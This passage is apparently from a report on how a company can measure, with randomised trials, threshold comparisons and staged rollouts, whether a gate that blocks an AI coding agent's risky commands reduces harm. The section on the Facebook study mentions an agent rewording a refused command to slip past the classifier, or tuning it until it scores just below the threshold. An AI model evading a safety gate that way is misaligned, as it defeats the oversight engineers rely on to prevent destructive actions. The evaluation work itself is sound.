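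If the company adds caution at random, the gate will flag commands live in 2,700 sessions that the company then allows to continue, and it should expect about 144 of those sessions to end in harm. Those harms would have happened without the trial too, but an engineer whose database the agent deleted could reasonably ask why nobody stopped a command that the software had just flagged. The company can address this by always blocking the most dangerous commands and randomising only the rest. It would get no new data on what the most dangerous commands do when they run, but the old log already covers that.

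Sometimes blocking a command is riskier than running it, for example when the block leaves a service offline or a security hole open. The company should exempt such commands from the trial. The measured *q* then doesn't apply to them, so the gate needs the same exemption when it goes live.

A company can test a looser gate by running some refused commands in an isolated copy of its systems, or by allowing a few that score just above the threshold while an engineer watches. The engineer may step in, so the second approach only shows what happens in supervised sessions.

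### What to record

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The probability of a block at each draw, and the result | Provides the weights |
| The gate's score and verdict on every action, even when it doesn't act | Finds the unblocked sessions that match the blocked ones |
| Everything that the agent and the gate saw | Lets the company test a different gate on the same records |
| The mode in force at each step, with the model and gate versions | Prevents the analyst from assigning sessions to the wrong group |
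| The user, team and workspace | Shows which sessions could affect one another |
| The time and cause of each harm | Places the harm before or after the block |

The probability is easy to neglect because it seems obvious while the trial is running. Suppose the company blocks 10% of flagged sessions in a quiet month and 50% in a month of risky work. Blocking makes no difference in this example:

| Month | Harm rate, blocked or not | Blocked sessions | Harms | Unblocked sessions | Harms |
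|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 2% | 150 | 3 | 1,350 | 27 |
| Risky | 8% | 750 | 60 | 750 | 60 |

Pooling the months makes the gate look dangerous, because harm follows 7% of blocked commands but only 4.1% of unblocked ones. Weighting each blocked session by the inverse of its recorded probability of being blocked gives weights of 10 and 2, and an estimated harm rate of (3 × 10 + 60 × 2) / 3,000 = 5%. The same calculation for the unblocked sessions gives 5%.

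A session can run in a different mode from the one in the settings. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists two such bugs, both fixed in version 2.1.251 of Claude Code. New installations started their first session in manual mode even when the account's default was auto mode, and an administrator's instruction to disable auto mode did not take effect in sessions that were already running. An analyst who relied on the settings would have put both kinds of session in the wrong group.

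### Choosing the probability of a block

One in ten is a convenient share but not necessarily the best one. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* works out which probabilities make a later importance-sampling estimate most accurate. An organisation that knows nothing about the outcomes or the policy it will evaluate should give every action the same probability, because this minimises the worst-case error. If it knows both, the best propensity for action *a* is proportional to

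*π(a)* × √*h(a)*,

where *π(a)* is the target policy's probability of the action and *h(a)* is how often the outcome follows it. The formula favours actions that contribute most to the noise in the estimate.

A gate always refuses a flagged command, so *π* is 1 for blocking and 0 for allowing. The formula then says to block every time. If the company wants only the gated harm rate, it should simply run the gate, and 10,000 sessions would give it about 300 blocks. But it also wants a current break-even rate. For several candidate policies, the paper replaces *π(a)* with the square root of the average of *π(a)*². With the gated and ungated agents as equally important candidates, this is the same for both actions, so only the harm rates matter. If they are 1% after a block and 5.33% without one, the best share of flagged sessions to block is

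√0.01 / (√0.01 + √0.0533) = 30%.

The company already has 3,000 unblocked sessions in its old log, which is a reason to block more than that.

The paper also gives a condition under which trying an action is certain to reduce the error compared with never trying it. With 3,000 flagged sessions and a *q* of 1%, the company would meet this condition by blocking at least 3.3% of the sessions, so blocking one in ten is enough.

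The outcome in the paper is a good one, such as a user playing a recommended song, and the best logging policy produces at least as much of it as the target policy does. When the outcome is harm, the same formula favours harmful actions. For a target policy that allows 10% of flagged commands, the formula would give a logging policy that allows about 20% during the trial. A company should therefore set a limit on harm first, then choose probabilities that keep harm within it.

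An experiment can reveal much more with the same number of trials if it leaves out irrelevant actions. In one of the paper's simulations, the target policy chose among the best 10 of 10,000 items. A log of 1,000 recommendations concentrated on promising items was as informative as 100,000 spread evenly over all of them. Blocking at random across all of an agent's actions would be similarly wasteful.

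The company has to guess the harm rates before the trial, and bad guesses can make the design worse than an even split. The paper recommends closing part of the gap between each guess and the average, in proportion to how much of the variation in the guesses is noise. If half the variation is noise and the average is 5%, a guess of 9% becomes 7%.

These results cover single decisions with immediate outcomes, and the tests were simulations. The results apply to the company's trial because each session has one random draw, and the company can treat everything after the draw as the outcome.

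### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

A company that already runs a gate can learn something about how refusals affect later harm without randomising. If the gate refuses commands that score above 0.94, a command at 0.941 and one at 0.939 are almost alike, but the gate refuses only the first. If the rate of later harm changes sharply at 0.94, the refusal is the likely cause. Statisticians call this comparison regression discontinuity.

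Users may override some refusals and stop some commands that the gate allowed. The "fuzzy" version of the method corrects for this by dividing one jump by another:

effect of a block = (change in harm rate at the threshold) / (change in share blocked at the threshold).

For example, suppose people or the gate stop 5% of commands just below the threshold and 95% just above it, and the harm rate falls from 4% to 1.3%. Blocking a command then reduces the harm rate by 2.7 / 0.9 = 3 percentage points.

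#### The Facebook study

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues applied the fuzzy method to 412 million comments that adults in the United States posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid a comment from the default view if it scored above one threshold, and deleted it and warned its author if it scored above a higher one. User reports and other systems also affected what happened, so crossing a threshold changed the chance of an intervention but didn't fully determine it.

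For each thread or user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 5 percentage points of a threshold, and gave more weight to comments closer to it. They counted how many later comments Facebook hid or deleted. The table shows the effect of a deletion, with the average just below the threshold in brackets where the paper gives one.

| Group | Later comments hidden or deleted | Later comments in total |
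|---|---|---|
| Threads with up to 20 comments | 0.95 fewer (1.5) | 13.2 fewer (27.7) |
| The same threads, without the original author | 0.88 fewer | 7.4 fewer |
| Longer threads | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| First-time offenders, after 7 days | 0.12 fewer (0.23) | 4.6 fewer (13) |
| First-time offenders, after 28 days | 0.19 fewer | No clear effect |

Deletion also reduced rule-breaking by repeat offenders over three of the four periods studied. Hiding a comment had no clear effect on threads or users.

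In the short threads, rule-breaking fell by roughly 60%, but total comments also fell by nearly half, so much of the improvement may have come from conversations ending early. The results for first-time offenders are better evidence of a change in behaviour, because the reduction in rule-breaking lasted while the effect on commenting faded.

If the outcome is the number of later blocks, someone who learns to phrase threats so that the classifier misses them would look reformed. This weakness would matter more with an AI agent, which can reword a refused command to avoid a second refusal and still delete the folder. The company should count harm after a block instead.

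Rewording can also undermine the comparison. An agent that learns why the gate refused its command could revise the command until it scores 0.93, and the commands just below the threshold would then no longer resemble those just above it. The researchers checked for this kind of problem by confirming that comments did not bunch on one side of a threshold and that behaviour before the comment did not jump there. Using only the first command near the threshold in each session avoids most of the problem.

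#### Only near the threshold

The Facebook results apply to comments close to the two thresholds, so hiding might have a clear effect on comments with higher scores. Facebook hid comments just below the deletion threshold, so at that threshold the study compares deletion with hiding, not with leaving the comment in place.

Similarly, the company could learn what a block does at a score of 0.94 but not at 0.99, where the agent may be attempting something quite different. The result therefore can't replace *q*, which is an average over all 3,000 flagged sessions. It is more useful for deciding whether to move the threshold slightly.

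The method also needs a numerical score and a lot of data. The main analysis of short threads used 190,885 threads. If 200 of the company's sessions had a command scoring within 0.01 of the threshold, and 5% of those sessions led to harm, the company would have only 10 harmful sessions to analyze. It could learn more by randomly choosing whether to block each command in a wider band of scores, such as 0.90 to 0.98. This would cover more kinds of command, and borderline scores already give the least clear guidance on whether to block.

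### Targeted probes

Instead of waiting for suitable cases to arise, an auditor can run trials designed to produce them. Li and colleagues call these trials probes and aim them at situations that the target policy often enters but the log rarely covers. They measure the gap as

mismatch = Σ *d(s, a)*² / *m(s, a)*,

where *d(s, a)* is how often the target policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *m(s, a)* is how often that pair appears in the log and probes combined. Both are shares that add up to 1, with later steps counting for less. The mismatch is 1 if the data match the target policy exactly, and it is infinite if the data lack something that the policy does. For a fixed number of sessions, a smaller mismatch gives a lower upper bound on the estimate's mean squared error.

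We can apply this to the gate by treating each session as one unit. The gated agent has 97% of its sessions without a block and 3% with one. If every probe is a blocked session added to the old log, the mismatch is:

| Blocked sessions added | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite |
| 30 | 4.0 |
| 300 | 1.3 |
| 3,000 | 1.0 |

The first few hundred blocks provide most of the benefit. However, the mismatch overstates how useful the data are for measuring harm. Dividing the number of sessions by the mismatch suggests that the log and 300 blocks are equivalent to about 79,000 live sessions of the gated agent. If *q* is 1%, the true figure for estimating the harm rate is about 21,000, because harm is concentrated in the blocked sessions, where data are scarcest. Li and colleagues leave the design of probes for the worst outcomes to future work.

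#### How the method chooses trials

A probe can't normally start in the middle of a session, so the agent has to reach the situation of interest through its own actions and the environment's responses. Li and colleagues therefore consider only patterns of visits that some policy could produce. They estimate from the log how the environment responds, find the feasible pattern with the smallest mismatch, and run a policy that produces it. They then use the new data to improve their estimate and repeat the process, usually for three rounds.

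The method was tested on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains driving scenes of about nine seconds each. Human drivers produced the log, and the target policy was a driving system trained in simulation. The outcome was a penalty for leaving the road or overlapping another object. The probes ran in a simulator called Waymax, so they put nobody at risk.

The table shows the typical error, multiplied by 100, with 1,000 logged scenes. Without probes it was about 3.8.

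| Probes | Partly random driving | Target policy itself | Designed probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.57 | 3.11 | 2.48 |
| 50 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| 200 | 2.51 | 1.44 | 1.39 |

Designed probes helped most when the budget was small. With 200 probes, running the target policy did about as well. With only 500 logged scenes and 100 probes, running the target policy had a slightly smaller error (1.55 versus 1.72), though the difference could be due to chance.

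The company's first gate probably doesn't need such an elaborate design, because blocking only where the gate fires already puts the trials where data are missing. Designed probes could be more useful later, when the log contains refusals of some kinds of command but few of others. The analyst would first have to sort transcripts into groups, which is harder than grouping driving scenes. For the driving scenes, the Waymo study used 40 groups of situations and 25 of actions. The method minimises estimation error but doesn't limit harm, so the probes belong in a test environment.

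### Randomising by user or team

Randomly blocking commands within sessions measures what happens after a refusal when engineers are used to an agent without a gate. An engineer who sees a refusal in one out of ten flagged sessions has less reason to change her habits than one whose gate stops every flagged command. To measure those changes, the company has to give some engineers the gate in all their sessions and other engineers no gate at all.

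The company should assign the gate to whole teams when engineers share a repository or settings, because they can affect one another's results. Team assignment also lets the company compare total harm and harm per completed task when the gate changes how much people use the agent.

The price is a less precise estimate, because sessions from the same person or team tend to resemble one another. The usual correction divides the number of sessions by

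1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of sessions in each group and *r* is the correlation between them. Suppose the company has 500 engineers with 6 flagged sessions each and the correlation is 0.05. If it assigns the gate by engineer, 300 blocked sessions are worth 240 independent ones. With teams of 10, each team has 60 flagged sessions, and the same 300 are worth only about 76. They would also come from just 5 teams, so one unusual team could decide the result. A better design would give the gate to 25 of the 50 teams.

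Some engineers will switch the gate off, and others will find a way to switch it on. The analyst should still compare the groups as the company assigned them, because regrouping people by the mode they switched to would bring back the selection problem. The company can then divide the difference in harm by the difference in gate use, as in the fuzzy threshold method. If the assigned groups differ by 0.07 percentage points in harm and 70 percentage points in gate use, the effect on people who followed their assignment is 0.1 percentage points. This assumes that the assignment affects harm only through the gate.

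### Changing the default in stages

A company that has decided to introduce a gate can still learn from the order in which people receive it. For example, Hall reported in *PSA* (2026) that Claude Code's auto mode became the default for the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026, but remained optional for enterprise customers and people using Claude through the API or a cloud provider. Anthropic said this would give administrators time to review the change.

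The delay created a comparison group for several weeks. According to Anthropic's documentation, terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan now start in auto mode by default from version 2.1.283. The change probably came between September 18, the date of version 2.1.277 in Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog*, and September 28, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the wider default.

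An analyst could compare how harm changed in the two groups over that period, a method called difference in differences. Here are invented harm rates:

| Group | Before August 14 | After August 14 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New default | 0.30% | 0.20% | −0.10 points |
| Still optional | 0.20% | 0.17% | −0.03 points |

The estimated effect of the new default is −0.10 − (−0.03) = −0.07 points. The groups can start at different levels, because the method compares only the changes. It assumes that harm would have changed by the same amount in both groups if the default had stayed the same. A new model that reached one group first, or a security campaign among enterprise customers, would break this assumption. Several months of earlier data would show whether harm normally changes by similar amounts in both groups.

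The result also measures the effect of changing the default rather than the effect of the gate itself. Some subscribers already used auto mode, some had fixed a different default, and others switched back. If the share of sessions in auto mode rose by 50 percentage points more under the new default than in the other group, the effect on the sessions that the default switched to auto mode would be −0.07 / 0.5, or −0.14 points.

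Anthropic might struggle to make this comparison from reviewed transcripts, because few enterprise customers may have agreed to share their data. A company that runs its own agent can usually see all its teams' records.

The company can also randomize the order in which teams get the gate, which Anthropic did not do when it divided customers by plan. With 50 teams, the company could give the gate to 10 more randomly chosen teams each month for five months. In each of the first four months, it can compare teams with and without the gate while they use the same model and face the same events. The company can stop after the first 10 teams if the refusals cause more damage than they prevent. Otherwise, every team will have the gate by the fifth month.
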